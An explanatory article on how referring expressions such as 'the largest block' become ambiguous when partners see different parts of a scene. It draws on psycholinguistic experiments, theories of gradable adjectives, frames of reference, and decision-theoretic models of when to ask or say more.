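# Ambiguous instructions between partners who see different parts of a scene

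## What it means to share a scene but not a view

Two people working with the same objects do not always see the same ones. A screen may hide some from one person, or the two may stand in different places. An instruction that is clear to the person who gives it can then direct the other person to the wrong object, to several objects or to none. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people pick out objects for one another. Builders of AI systems now face the same difficulty when several agents work in one environment.

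Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated two people on opposite sides of an upright grid of sixteen slots, some of which were blocked on one side. The person on that side, the director, had a photograph of how the objects should end up and told the other what to move. In one arrangement, the grid held three candles, and the smallest was in a blocked slot, so the director saw only the other two. The director asked for "the small candle", meaning the smaller of those two, but the listener could see all three, and the phrase better described the smallest one.

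The director has spoken correctly, and the listener has heard every word. The listener could work out which candle the director means, since a director who cannot see the smallest candle can hardly be asking for it. But to do so, the listener must consider what is visible from the director's side of the grid, and the words alone do not prompt that.

The *scene* is the environment the partners share, here the whole grid. A *view* is what one partner can see of the scene and how it looks from that partner's position. The *speaker* gives the instruction and the *listener* must act on it, though studies also call them director and matcher, giver and follower, or leader and follower. Engineers use the term *partial observability* when a participant's observations do not reveal the whole state of the environment. Here, the director could not see all the objects, but the listener could. "The small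 candle" is a *referring expression*, a phrase meant to pick out a particular thing, which is called its *referent*.

*Common ground* is, loosely, what both partners know and know that they share. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) defines it more strictly. A fact is common ground for two people when both have information that it is true and both also have information that they stand in this very relation to it. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses a story about a cinema to show why the second condition matters. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob reads the correction and circles it in red, and Ann later sees the circled correction, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has. Both now know which film is showing, but if Ann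 asks Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will probably think of *A Day at the Races*, because he believes that she still relies on the morning paper.

The same thing could happen at the grid. Suppose the director had peeked behind the cover without the listener noticing, and now wanted the actual smallest candle. A considerate listener would then pick the wrong one, believing that the director couldn't see the smallest.

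Clark and Marshall could extend their story indefinitely by adding layers of "Ann knows that Bob knows", but people do not check an endless list before they speak. They proposed that people look for a single piece of evidence that settles all the layers at once. The best evidence is physical presence, as when a candle stands on the table between Ann and Bob, both look at it, and each sees the other looking. If Ann assumes that Bob is attending at the same moment and is rational, the remaining layers follow. A cover on one side of the grid removes this evidence for one candle but not for the other two.

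### What each partner has to keep track of

Common ground is only one part of what a partner may have to represent. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, distinguish what only I can see, what we both can see, and what only my partner can see. The candles divide up like this:

| | For the speaker | For the listener |
|---|---|---|
| What only I see | Nothing | The smallest candle |
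| What we both see | The two larger candles | The two larger candles |
| What only my partner sees | Whatever the blocked slots contain | Nothing |

The partners therefore face different tasks. The listener has to ignore an object they can see, which may take effort, but they have all the facts needed to do it. The speaker has to allow for objects without knowing what they are, or whether they are there at all. Hawkins and colleagues call these "known unknowns", and the speaker can't tell whether one of them is a candle by studying the visible objects. The speaker can only weigh the possibilities and perhaps say more than the visible objects require. In their example, you are helping someone spot your dog in a busy park. You may see only one dog and still prefer "the little terrier with the blue collar", because your listener may see other dogs.

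The part that only the partner sees is also the easiest for a theory to leave out. Many accounts of perspective-taking compare a person's own view with the common ground. For the speaker at the grid, these are the same, because the listener can see everything the speaker can. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such an account predicts the speaker will talk exactly as if there were no covers. Most experiments have placed covers on one side only, so one of the three parts is empty for each participant. In real rooms, views are seldom blocked on one side only, and each partner may see something the other cannot.

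### Seeing more, seeing less, and seeing from another place

When the listener sees more than the speaker, a description may also fit an object the speaker cannot see, either as well as it fits the intended object or better. *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction* describes a simpler version of the grid, with two candles, one of which the director cannot see. "The candle" then fits one object for the director and two for the matcher, which gives the matcher at least a reason to hesitate. With three candles and the word "small", there is no such tie, because the hidden candle fits the description best. Words for position can have the same effect. In another of Keysar and colleagues' arrangements, the director asked for "the bottom block" while a lower block, visible only to the listener, stood in the bottom row.

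A listener who sees less of a scene than the speaker may be unable to see the intended object or the landmark that identifies it. Udagawa and Aizawa (2019), in *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context*, gave pairs of people overlapping views of a field of dots and asked them to agree on one dot that both could see. One player reported three dots in a line, with the middle one the largest and darkest. The partner answered, "I don't see that". The description identifies the middle dot by its two neighbours, so a partner who could see that dot but not its neighbours would have had the same problem.

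A speaker can sometimes refer to an object that the listener has not yet seen. Clark and Marshall observe that Ann can say "Please pass the salt" before Bob has noticed any salt, because Bob can look for it. They call this the assumption of locatability. It holds for a listener who can turn around or walk into the next room, but fails for one behind a fixed screen. Partners may also remember the scene differently. In the simulated home of *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), each agent keeps a record of where objects are and updates it only from its own field of view. If one agent moves an apple from the kitchen to a table while its partner is in another room, an instruction about "the apple on the table" may send the partner looking for an apple that its record still places in the kitchen.

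Both asymmetries often occur together. Udagawa and Aizawa paired players who each saw seven dots, four to six of them visible to both. Each player therefore had at least one dot that the other couldn't see, and could expect the other to have one too.

Partners can also see all the same objects but from different places. *MaRiO* (2026), which tests whether AI models can combine the camera images of several agents, defines "left" as the agent's own left, at right angles to its viewing direction, and "ahead" as the direction in which its camera points. Two agents that face each other across a table will then disagree about which of two cups is on the left. Common ground does not help much, because both cups belong to it. The agents have to settle whose left to use. People get confused in the same way. Keysar and colleagues gave their director, an assistant who followed a script, photographs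 that supposedly showed a mirror image of his view, so that he could make the occasional left-right mistake and seem like an ordinary participant.

Psychologists distinguish two skills. *Level-1 perspective-taking* is working out what another person can see, which is enough for the candles. *Level-2 perspective-taking* is working out how things look from where that person is, which is needed for the cups.

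### From drawings on cards to artificial agents

The early experiments on reference did not hide any objects. In studies from 1964 and 1966, recounted by Clark and Bangerter, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people describe odd line drawings so that a partner could put them in order. People first called one drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after several rounds, just "the martini". The average description shrank from ten words to two when the partner could respond, but it did not shrink when people spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener.

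The theory of the time did not account for this. In 1970 the psychologist David Olson described the speaker as surveying a set of alternatives and choosing a description just sufficient to single out the target. Clark and Bangerter object that this makes reference something a speaker does alone, in a single step and without regard to the person addressed. The candle example shows another weakness. "The small candle" satisfies Olson's rule given the two candles the director sees, but the rule does not specify whose alternatives count.

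Clark and Marshall answered that the alternatives must come from mutual knowledge, and they noted that many earlier models had avoided the question. Their example was Terry Winograd's 1972 program, in which a person gave commands to a simulated robot. The person knew everything the robot knew, and the program could not represent a commander who knew less. Clark and Marshall considered this typical of models in both psychology and artificial intelligence.

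In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), pairs of students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each student with the same twelve abstract tangram figures. One student, the director, described the figures in a target order, and the other, the matcher, arranged her own set to match. Over six rounds, the directors in eight pairs went from an average of 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 turns to about one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that a reference is a joint product, in which the speaker presents a description, the listener accepts it or signals that it will not do, and the two repair it until both believe it has served its purpose. Later researchers call this exchange of evidence *grounding*. The screen hid only the order of the figures. Both students knew they had the same twelve candidates, so the experiment shows how people agree on a description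 when the alternatives are not in doubt. The covered slots in the candle experiment put the alternatives in doubt as well.

Research on artificial agents developed in a similar way. In a *referential game*, one program sees a target, such as an image, and sends a signal that another program must use to find the target. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, classified the many variants. They call a game partially observable when the sender sees only the target and none of the other images from which the receiver must choose. The sender is then like a director who sees one candle, with everything else behind covers. One such game had 127 other images and limited messages to fourteen symbols. Denamganaï and Walker also distinguish games in which both programs receive the same image from games in which they may see the same object from different viewpoints, and they knew of only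 one study of the second kind.

Udagawa and Aizawa built their dot task because dialogue systems had mostly trained on scenes that both partners saw in full, or on facts that words could state without ambiguity. They note that with a fully shared view, a player could solve every round by saying "select the darkest dot". Partial views rule out that strategy, and their players succeeded less often when they shared fewer dots.

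A task labeled "partially observable" can still avoid the difficulty of partners having different views. PARTNR, a benchmark for robots that help a person with household tasks, has a setting of that name in which the robot also receives whatever the human perceives. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* removed this access, so that each agent had to rely on its own field of view. Half a century before, Winograd's human commander had much the same access to what the robot perceived.

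### What the listener can no longer do

A mismatch between views matters because the listener has to act. Clark and Marshall describe a reference as successful when the listener neither gets the wrong referent nor has to ask "Which one?" *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which is about robots and other agents in physical space, similarly defines an instruction as ambiguous if it forces the agent to make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification. Vagueness that does not harm the action does not count as ambiguity.

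The most obvious failure is a wrong action. Some of Keysar and colleagues' listeners picked up and moved the object hidden from the speaker, and those who chose correctly took longer than when there was no competing object. How serious a wrong action is depends on whether it can be undone. If a visitor asks to see "this book" and you hand over one that was behind your monitor, the visitor will correct you. If a robot has thrown out the wrong box, a correction comes too late.

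A listener may also get stuck when an instruction matches nothing they can see, or too many things, and they have no way to find out more. Unlike most people, many artificial agents can't ask for clarification. In the basic referential game, for example, the receiver gets one message and must choose without replying.

When partners can ask each other questions, doing so takes time. In the first round of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, matchers asked for more description on 36% of the placements, even though both partners had identical figures in front of them. The questions seem to have helped, since pairs made errors on only 2% of placements over the whole session. Other tasks limit how much partners can ask. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), two partners see different views of one room and must answer a question about it with at most ten messages each. Only one of the objects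 among the possible answers appears in both views, so the partners have to use some of those messages to find out what the other can see.

The definition in terms of guesswork and questions misses listeners who feel no doubt. A listener who sees all three candles and does not think about the director finds "the small candle" unambiguous, so she has nothing to guess and no reason to ask. If the speaker cannot see what happens next, the result may be a *silent misunderstanding*, in which each partner settles on a different referent and both believe that they agree. An "okay" from the listener does not rule this out because, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note, a listener who lets the conversation go on shows only that she believes she has understood.

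## How the view changes what "the largest" refers to

Size words easily lead to misunderstandings that neither partner notices, because almost any group of objects has a largest member. Suppose three cubic blocks with edges of 4, 6 and 8 cm stand on a table, and a partition hides the 8 cm block from the speaker. The speaker says "move the largest block" and means the 6 cm block. The listener sees all three, so she takes the phrase to mean the 8 cm block. They differ only in the *comparison set*, the group of objects each of them is comparing. They agree on what "largest" means and on the size of every block they both see.

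### How "largest", "the" and "large" work

The largest member of a set is the one that reaches a size no other member reaches. In the speaker's set, only one block reaches 6 cm, so that block is the largest. In the listener's set, two blocks reach 6 cm but only one reaches 8 cm, so "the largest" refers to a different block. If two blocks tie for the top size, strictly speaking neither is the largest, because neither reaches a size that the other doesn't.

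"The" requires that exactly one object fit the description, so Krasikova, in *Definiteness in Superlatives*, analyses "the highest mountain" as the one mountain with a height that no other mountain in the comparison set reaches. Since a superlative can never fit two objects at once, "the largest block" usually meets this requirement in both partners' views, even if a different block meets it in each. By contrast, a speaker who sees only one block can say "the block", but a listener who sees two immediately knows that the description is incomplete.

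A thing counts as "large" if its size passes some standard, which the word itself does not fix. Van Deemter, in *Generating Referring Expressions that Involve Gradable Properties* (2006), gives the example of three mice that measure 5, 8 and 10 cm. "The large mouse" is the 10 cm one, while "the two large mice" are the 8 and 10 cm ones, so the 8 cm mouse counts as large only in the second phrase. Citing the linguist Christopher Kennedy, van Deemter leaves the standard to the speaker. The listener can work it out from the number of mice that must exceed it. When a description contains only what is needed to identify the referent, van Deemter treats "the large mouse" and "the largest mouse" as equivalent.

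Some experiments suggest that "the large block" shifts with the view much as "the largest block" does. Van Deemter showed readers a row of numbers, two of them in brackets, and asked whether it was correct to say that "the two high numbers" were in brackets. Readers accepted this only when the brackets enclosed the two highest numbers in the row. In an eye-tracking experiment by Julie Sedivy and colleagues, which van Deemter recounts, people heard phrases such as "the tall cup" while they looked at two cups and some other objects. They first looked at the right cup after 538 milliseconds if it was tall for a cup, and after 554 if it was not, so they seem to have judged "tall" mainly against the other cup in view and hardly against cups in general.

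The plain form may give the listener slightly more warning, though. If two mice measure 10 and 9.9 cm, van Deemter considers "the largest mouse" a better description than "the large mouse". When speakers in the experiments used the plain form, the gap in size was almost always wide. Suppose the hidden block measured 6.2 cm instead of 8. A listener who heard "the large block" would see that the two largest blocks were nearly equal and might wonder why the speaker chose that phrase, whereas "the largest block" would not seem odd.

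One could avoid the problem by giving "large" a fixed boundary. FOG, an early program that wrote weather forecasts, used fixed boundaries to decide when to call rain heavy. If "large" meant "over 5 cm", both partners would classify every block alike, and the listener would find two large blocks and notice the ambiguity. But van Deemter shows that a fixed boundary would make the word less useful. With one boundary for all dogs, presumably every chihuahua would be small and every alsatian large, so "the large chihuahua" would describe nothing and "the large alsatian" would be no better than "the alsatian". Size words are useful because they adapt to the objects at hand, but this also means they can mislead a partner who has different objects at hand.

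In van Deemter's own method for generating descriptions, the view matters at the step where the program replaces a measurement with "largest". The program stores sizes in centimetres. To describe a 14 cm mouse among three smaller mice and a 14 cm rat, it first selects "mouse", which rules out the rat, and then "14 cm", which rules out the other mice. If all the other mice are smaller, it then replaces "14 cm" with "largest". For the speaker at the table, the same step would turn "the 6 cm block" into "the largest block". Both phrases identify the same block among the two that the speaker sees, but the listener sees three, and among those only "the 6 cm block" still identifies it. The replacement is sound for a program with a single list of objects. Van Deemter defines the comparison set as the objects of the right kind that are "perceptually available", without specifying to whom.

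"Largest" applies only to the objects that the rest of the phrase describes, so an extra word can happen to exclude a hidden object. If the 4 and 6 cm blocks are red and the hidden 8 cm block is blue, "the largest red block" means the 6 cm block to both partners, and the speaker never learns that "red" prevented a mistake.

Comparison sets can also differ when nothing blocks anyone's view, because people attend to some objects more than others. Van Deemter imagines four dogs. The three most prominent measure 20, 50 and 60 cm, and the least prominent measures 70 cm. A listener who considers only the three prominent dogs will take "the large dog" to mean the 60 cm one, while a listener who considers all four will take it to mean the 70 cm one.

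### Which mismatches the listener can notice

The effect of a hidden block depends on its size and on which partner cannot see it. In each arrangement below, the speaker says "the largest block". Both partners see everything except what the first column lists as hidden.

| Arrangement | Speaker means | Listener finds | Outcome | Warning in the listener's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker cannot see the 4 cm block | 8 cm block | 8 cm block | Same referent | None needed |
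| The speaker cannot see the 8 cm block | 6 cm block | 8 cm block | Different referents | None |
| The listener cannot see the 8 cm block | 8 cm block | 6 cm block | Different referents | None |
| There is a second 8 cm block, which the speaker cannot see | The 8 cm block in view | Two 8 cm blocks | Several candidates | A tie for largest |
| The listener cannot see any of the blocks | 8 cm block | Nothing | No candidate | Nothing fits |

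Hiding the 4 cm block from the speaker does not change what "the largest" refers to, and neither would hiding the 6 cm block, since the 8 cm block is still the largest. Partners with different views can therefore use "largest" successfully for a long time, until one of them cannot see the largest object.

When the partners settle on different blocks, the listener could discover the mismatch if the partition hides the 8 cm block from the speaker, because she then has the facts she needs, as with the hidden candle. If the block is hidden from the listener instead, she can at most suspect that something stands behind the partition, and it is the speaker who has the facts needed to notice and prevent the mistake.

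A superlative rarely leaves a listener without a candidate. In Udagawa and Aizawa's dot game, a mismatch became clear because one player could not find the three dots in a line. That player had seven dots of various sizes, so "the largest dot" alone would almost certainly have matched one of them, quite possibly the wrong one. More detail gives the listener more chances to notice a mismatch.

Number words help in a similar way. On van Deemter's analysis, "the two large blocks" requires two blocks that are larger than the rest, so there must be at least one other block. Suppose a speaker who sees all three blocks says this to a listener who sees only the 4 and 6 cm ones. The listener has no smaller block to contrast them with, which suggests that the speaker sees something the listener doesn't. Even "largest" carries a little information of this kind. Van Deemter's program avoids calling something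 "the shortest black mouse" if there is only one black mouse, because the phrase might suggest that there are others. A listener who sees a single block and hears "the largest block" can suspect that there are more.

### The block that looks largest

So far a block's size has meant the length of its edge, which is the same for everyone. How large a block looks also depends on its distance from the viewer. A block with edge *e* at distance *d* fills a visual angle of 2·arctan(*e*/(2*d*)). If the partition is removed, the speaker and the listener can face each other from 180 cm apart, with the 6 cm block 60 cm in front of the speaker and the 8 cm block 60 cm in front of the listener.

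| | From the speaker's side | From the listener's side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm block | 3.8° (at 120 cm) | 7.6° (at 60 cm) |
| 6 cm block | 5.7° (at 60 cm) | 2.9° (at 120 cm) |

Both people see both blocks, but the 6 cm block looks larger to the speaker and the 8 cm block looks larger to the listener. The smaller block looks larger when the ratio of the larger block's distance to the smaller block's distance exceeds the ratio of their edges. Here the edge ratio is 1.33 and the speaker is 120 cm from the 8 cm block, so any 6 cm block less than 90 cm away looks larger to the speaker.

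Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, generated 160 tabletop scenes in which a director figure faces the viewer across three or four numbered cubes and a partition hides one cube from the director. In 19 of the scenes, about one in eight, the cube that looked largest from the director's side was not actually the largest one the director could see. Each cube's edge was at least 1.2 times that of the next smaller cube, so a difference in distance of slightly more than a fifth could reverse the apparent order of two neighbouring sizes. Guo and colleagues scored answers by edge length, and leaving out the 19 scenes hardly affected their results.

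People usually allow for distance when they judge size, so a speaker who says "the largest block" normally means the one with the longest edge. Apparent size matters more when distance is hard to judge, for instance in a single photograph. Allowing for apparent size is harder for the listener than allowing for the partition. Working out that the partition hides a block from the speaker takes only level-1 perspective-taking, but working out which block looks largest to the speaker takes level-2.

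"Largest" can also leave open what to measure. This hardly matters for cubes, because the cube with the longest edge also has the greatest volume, but it does matter for other shapes. In experiments by Theo Herrmann and Werner Deutsch that van Deemter describes, people had to identify a candle that was both the tallest and the fattest. They tended to call it "the tall candle" when it stood out more in height and "the fat candle" when it stood out more in width. A partner who looks at a long box from its narrow end cannot see how long it is, and may think another box is the largest.

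### Left and right

Size words can still identify an object when partners see the same objects from different angles. Van Deemter showed 34 students sheets of paper with two triangles of different sizes, one of them circled. The students imagined they were on the phone to someone whose copy might be upside down, and completed a written answer that identified the circled triangle. All but one used size in most of their answers, and 27 did so every time. Turning a sheet upside down swaps left and right, but it doesn't change which triangle is larger. The imagined partner also had the same two triangles, so both people would be comparing the same objects.

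The meaning of "left", by contrast, depends on a *frame of reference*, a system of directions. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, distinguishes three kinds. A *relative* frame needs an object, a landmark and a viewpoint, as in "the ball is to the right of the lamp" from where someone stands. An *intrinsic* frame uses the landmark's own sides, as in "at the front of the chair", so it needs no viewpoint. An *absolute* frame uses fixed bearings, such as north.

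Two frames of reference can produce opposite descriptions of the same scene. Levelt (1996), in *Perspective Taking and Ellipsis in Spatial Descriptions*, shows a chair that faces the viewer with a ball beside it. The ball is to the right of the chair from the viewer's position, but on the chair's own left. English speakers use both frames and seldom say which one they are using.

Levelt found that listeners can misunderstand a description when they choose a different perspective from the speaker's. He recorded people describing patterns of coloured dots, and others drew the patterns from the recordings. Most speakers described where their gaze moved on the page, using words such as "up" and "right", and listeners usually drew those patterns correctly. Other speakers described the pattern as if they were walking through it, telling the listener to go "straight" or "turn right". Listeners tended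 to get these wrong in the same way. They took "straight" to mean "up", so they drew a line upward when it should have continued to the right. They could have told the two kinds of description apart because only the gaze descriptions used "up" and "down", but they ignored this clue.

Each frame requires something different of the partners:

- With a relative frame, the partners must keep track of each other's viewpoints. Two people who face each other across a table disagree about the left-right order of every pair of blocks between them, whereas a hidden block changes "the largest" only if it is larger than all the others. The remedy is to state the viewpoint, as in Levinson's example "to the right of the lamp, from your point of view".
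- An intrinsic frame works only if the landmark has a front and both partners can tell which way it faces. A ball or a plain cube has none. Even familiar objects cause trouble, since what Levelt calls the front of a church from outside is its back from inside.
- An absolute frame requires agreement on the bearings. Levelt notes that people can lose track of north in fog, in the dark or inside an unfamiliar building. Up and down are much safer, because gravity gives both partners the same vertical.

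The choice also affects a listener who has to imagine part of the scene from words alone. In a relative or absolute frame, if the ball is to the right of the tree and the tree is to the right of the flag, then the ball is to the right of the flag. Levelt shows that this inference fails in an intrinsic frame. A toy bear can be on a toy cow's right and a toy ape on the bear's right, while the ape is on the cow's left, because the animals face different ways. The listener has to know which way each landmark faces to build up the hidden part of the scene step by step.

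Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only absolute directions, so two speakers facing each other don't have to choose whose left to use. In English, partners who want to identify the same "leftmost block" need to agree on which direction is left and consider the same set of blocks.

### Descriptions that survive a change of view

Whether a block is the largest depends on which other blocks are in view, but whether it is red does not. If the speaker sees one red block and asks for "the red block", a listener who sees two can tell that the request is ambiguous. If the speaker asks for "the largest block" and the listener also sees a larger one, the phrase refers to that block instead in the listener's view. The listener can therefore usually notice when a description that does not compare objects fails. The failure goes unnoticed only if the listener cannot see the intended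 object but sees another one that fits.

Some words that come in degrees are also fairly safe. Whether a box is "empty" or a glass is "full" depends on an end point of a scale, which does not change with the other boxes or glasses in view.

**Colour** identifies an object only if both partners classify shades alike and only one object in either view has that colour. It fails when the shades are close, because the colour word then becomes a comparison. Van Deemter notes that "the green chair", said of two greenish chairs, would mean the one nearer to a typical green, and that people disagree about what a typical green is. Players in Udagawa and Aizawa's study often used "black" for the darkest dot in their view, even if it was not completely black. A partner who can see a darker dot will then pick that one.

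**Printed labels** identify an object without comparing it with others, but both partners must be able to read them, and no two objects may share one. Guo and colleagues painted each cube's number on all four of its vertical faces so that people saw the same number from any side. Numeric labels can make size words ambiguous, however, because "the largest block" might also mean the block with the largest number. In 40 of the 160 scenes, the block hidden from the director had the largest number, and in 95, a smaller block in the director's view had a larger number than the correct block.

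Absolute measurements undo the replacement in van Deemter's program. "The 6 cm block" describes the same block in every view, as long as the listener can measure it and no other block measures 6 cm. People without a ruler seldom talk like this. Van Deemter cites a conversation between people assembling a piece of garden furniture. The written instructions tended to identify bolts by their length in inches, but the people, who could see the same parts, said things like "the long bolt" unless they were reading or discussing the instructions. Someone who writes instructions cannot see what the reader has laid out, so they have more reason to give a measurement.

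**A shared landmark** works if both partners can see it and know which object it is. "The block that touches the lamp" refers to the same block from every side of the table. "The block in front of the lamp" depends on the viewpoint, and "the block nearest the lamp" is another superlative, so a nearer block that only the listener can see would replace the one the speaker means. The description of the landmark can cause the same problem. In another of van Deemter's examples, there are dogs in a 3 m shed and a 5 m shed, and a cat in a 6 m shed. "The dog in the large shed" is the one in the 5 m shed, because only the sheds with dogs in them count. If the listener could also see a dog in the 6 m shed, the phrase would refer to that dog, even though both partners could see all three sheds.

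A speaker can also keep the size word and name the comparison set. "The largest block that I can see" works for the three blocks because the listener can look at the partition and work out which ones the speaker sees. The phrase helps less when the listener doesn't know the limits of the speaker's view. Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, built a program that plays the dot game with people, in which neither player is told which dots the other can see. One person told the program about the lightest grey dot "in my entire view". The phrase did not identify which dots were in that view. But once the program had found the right dot, it could in principle have inferred that any lighter dot it saw was outside its partner's view.

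## What a rational speaker and listener would do

A listener seldom knows exactly what the speaker can see. Suppose the partition again stands between the speaker and the 8 cm block, but the listener can't tell whether the speaker is tall enough to see over it. "Move the largest block" means the 8 cm block if the speaker can see it and the 6 cm block if not. The listener can pick one or ask, and the speaker could have prevented the ambiguity by saying more. The best course depends on how likely the speaker is to see the 8 cm block, how bad a mistake would be, and how much effort it takes to ask or to say more.

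### A game with one payoff

Engineers have a general form for such problems, the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013), in *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, used it to model conversation. Its parts correspond to the blocks like this:

| Part of the model | At the table |
|---|---|
| States | Every possible arrangement of blocks and views, with every block the speaker might want |
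| Actions | Speaking, asking, moving a block |
| Transition probabilities | What the partners' actions do to the arrangement |
| Observations | What each partner may see or hear after a step |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each pair of observations is in a given state |
| Reward | A single score for both partners, which falls with every mistake, question or extra word |
| Initial belief | How likely each state is at the start |
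| Discount factor | How much less a later reward counts |

"Decentralized" means that each partner acts on their own observations and nobody pools them. Because the partners share one reward, neither gains by misleading the other. A message is another observation for the listener, which changes what they believe but doesn't move the blocks.

An instruction is evidence of what the speaker believes about the scene, which may differ from its true state. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes that earlier work on agents that suggest actions to each other assumed the suggestions depended on the true state, which becomes less reliable when agents know only part of that state. A listener who moves the 8 cm block because it is actually the largest makes the same assumption.

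To act optimally, each partner must consider everything the other may have observed. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 histories to consider after ten steps. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Approximate solutions can still produce cooperative communication. Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, placed two programs in a maze of 231 squares, where both had to reach the ace of spades. Each could see the card only from the card's own location. One type of program, ListenerBot, could act on messages but not send them. The other, DialogBot, kept an estimate of its partner's beliefs and chose messages for their effect on those beliefs. Over 500 starting positions, pairs of ListenerBots succeeded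 within 50 moves 84.4% of the time, and pairs of DialogBots 90.6%. DialogBots could both model a partner and send messages, so the comparison does not separate the benefits of the two abilities.

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires. DialogBot was not given these rules. Under some early strategies in the computation, it gave false locations for the card, but better strategies replaced these because confusing the partner led to less reward. To make the computation feasible, Vogel and colleagues merged the squares into 16 regions, kept only an average of what the partner might believe, and assumed that the partner did not model DialogBot in return.

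### What the listener should infer

The listener wants to know how likely each target is, given the words. For any one view, the probability that the speaker has that view, wants a certain target and says these words is the product of three terms: P(view) × P(target | view) × P(words | target, view). The vertical bar means "given". Since the listener does not know the view, she adds up the products for all the views the speaker might have:

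P(target | words) ∝ Σ P(view) × P(target | view) × P(words | target, view)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total for all targets makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production* (Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller, 2016) gives a sum of this form for listeners.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the partition hides the 8 cm block from the speaker. Suppose also that the speaker is equally likely to want any block they can see, and always calls the largest of these "the largest block".

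| The speaker sees | Chance of this view | "The largest" means | Chance that the speaker wants it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 cm blocks | 0.7 | 6 cm block | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| All three blocks | 0.3 | 8 cm block | 1/3 | 0.10 |

The phrase means the 6 cm block with probability 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. This is higher than the initial 0.7 because the phrase is evidence about what the speaker can see. A speaker who sees two blocks wants the largest half the time, but one who sees three wants it only a third of the time. The 6 cm block is therefore the better guess whenever the chance that the speaker cannot see the 8 cm block exceeds 0.4. Even a listener who thinks there is a 0.55 chance that the speaker sees all three blocks should move the 6 cm block.

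The answer also depends on speakers' word choice, because someone who sees only two blocks might well say "the larger block" instead of "the largest". If speakers with that view did so half the time, the first product would fall to 0.175, and "the largest" would mean the 6 cm block with probability 0.64.

The same method works for words that depend on a viewpoint. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* describes a model by Anderson and Dillon in which the listener weighs every pairing of a meaning with a perspective, then adds up the weights for each meaning across perspectives. If two cups sit between partners who face each other, and the speaker is equally likely to want either one, then "the left cup" is equally likely under both readings of "left". The listener can't infer from the words whose left the speaker means, so she has to rely on what she knows of the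 speaker's habits.

### When a question is worth asking

A listener who moves the 6 cm block will be wrong with probability 0.22. If a question always brings the right answer, she should ask whenever asking takes less than 0.22 times as long as she would lose to a wrong move. The question must take less than about 7 seconds if a wrong move takes 30 seconds to correct, but it can take 13 minutes if a wrong move wastes an hour.

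The threshold changes with the listener's estimate of the speaker's view:

| Chance that the speaker cannot see the 8 cm block | Chance that "the largest" means the 6 cm block | Better guess | Ask if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 cm | Never worth asking |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 8 cm | 0.27 of an error |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | Either | 0.50 of an error |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 6 cm | 0.22 of an error |
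| 0.9 | 0.93 | 6 cm | 0.07 of an error |
| 1 | 1 | 6 cm | Never worth asking |

A listener who never considers the speaker's view acts as if the first row applied, so she never asks. If the true chance is 0.7, she is wrong 78% of the time.

*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) derives the value of a message from the value of the beliefs it leads to. On this account, a question has no value if no possible answer would change what the listener does. Unhelpful answers also lower its value. If half the answers left the listener as unsure as before, the threshold at 0.7 would drop from 0.22 to 0.11.

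One mistake may also be worse than another. Suppose the instruction is to throw out the largest block, and the 6 cm block is irreplaceable. If losing it by mistake would be more than 3.5 times as bad as losing the 8 cm block by mistake, a listener who cannot ask should throw out the 8 cm block, even though the speaker probably meant the 6 cm one.

### When the speaker should say more

The speaker has to allow for objects that only the listener can see. Suppose the speaker sees one candle, and each of *k* cells hidden from the speaker independently holds another candle with probability *q*. The probability that "the candle" fits only one object in the listener's view is then (1 − *q*)^*k*. With four hidden cells and *q* = 0.1, that is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. The phrase is therefore ambiguous about a third of the time, even though the speaker sees only one candle.

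Now suppose that candles come in four equally common colours. A hidden candle shares the target's colour a quarter of the time, so each cell holds a matching candle with probability 0.025. "The red candle" is then unique with probability 0.975^4, or 0.90. A second adjective that is just as selective raises this to 0.98, a much smaller gain than the first adjective gives.

Whether the first adjective repays its cost depends on what the listener would do without it:

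- A listener who asks whenever two candles fit would have one less question to ask about a quarter of the time. The adjective pays if it costs less than a quarter of a question.
- A listener who picks at random among the candles that fit would be right 82% of the time after "the candle" and 95% after "the red candle". The adjective pays if it costs less than 0.13 times the cost of an error.
- A listener who always allows for the speaker's view makes no mistakes either way, so the adjective is wasted.

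"The largest block" can fail if a larger block is behind one of the covers. If each of the four cells holds one with probability 0.1, the phrase still picks out the intended block 66% of the time, as before. But a listener who goes by her own view is wrong every time there is a larger block, whereas one who picks at random between two candles is right half the time. Saying "the largest red block" would prevent an error in about 25% of cases, so the colour word prevents nearly twice as many errors here as it does with the candles.

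### Partners who reason about each other

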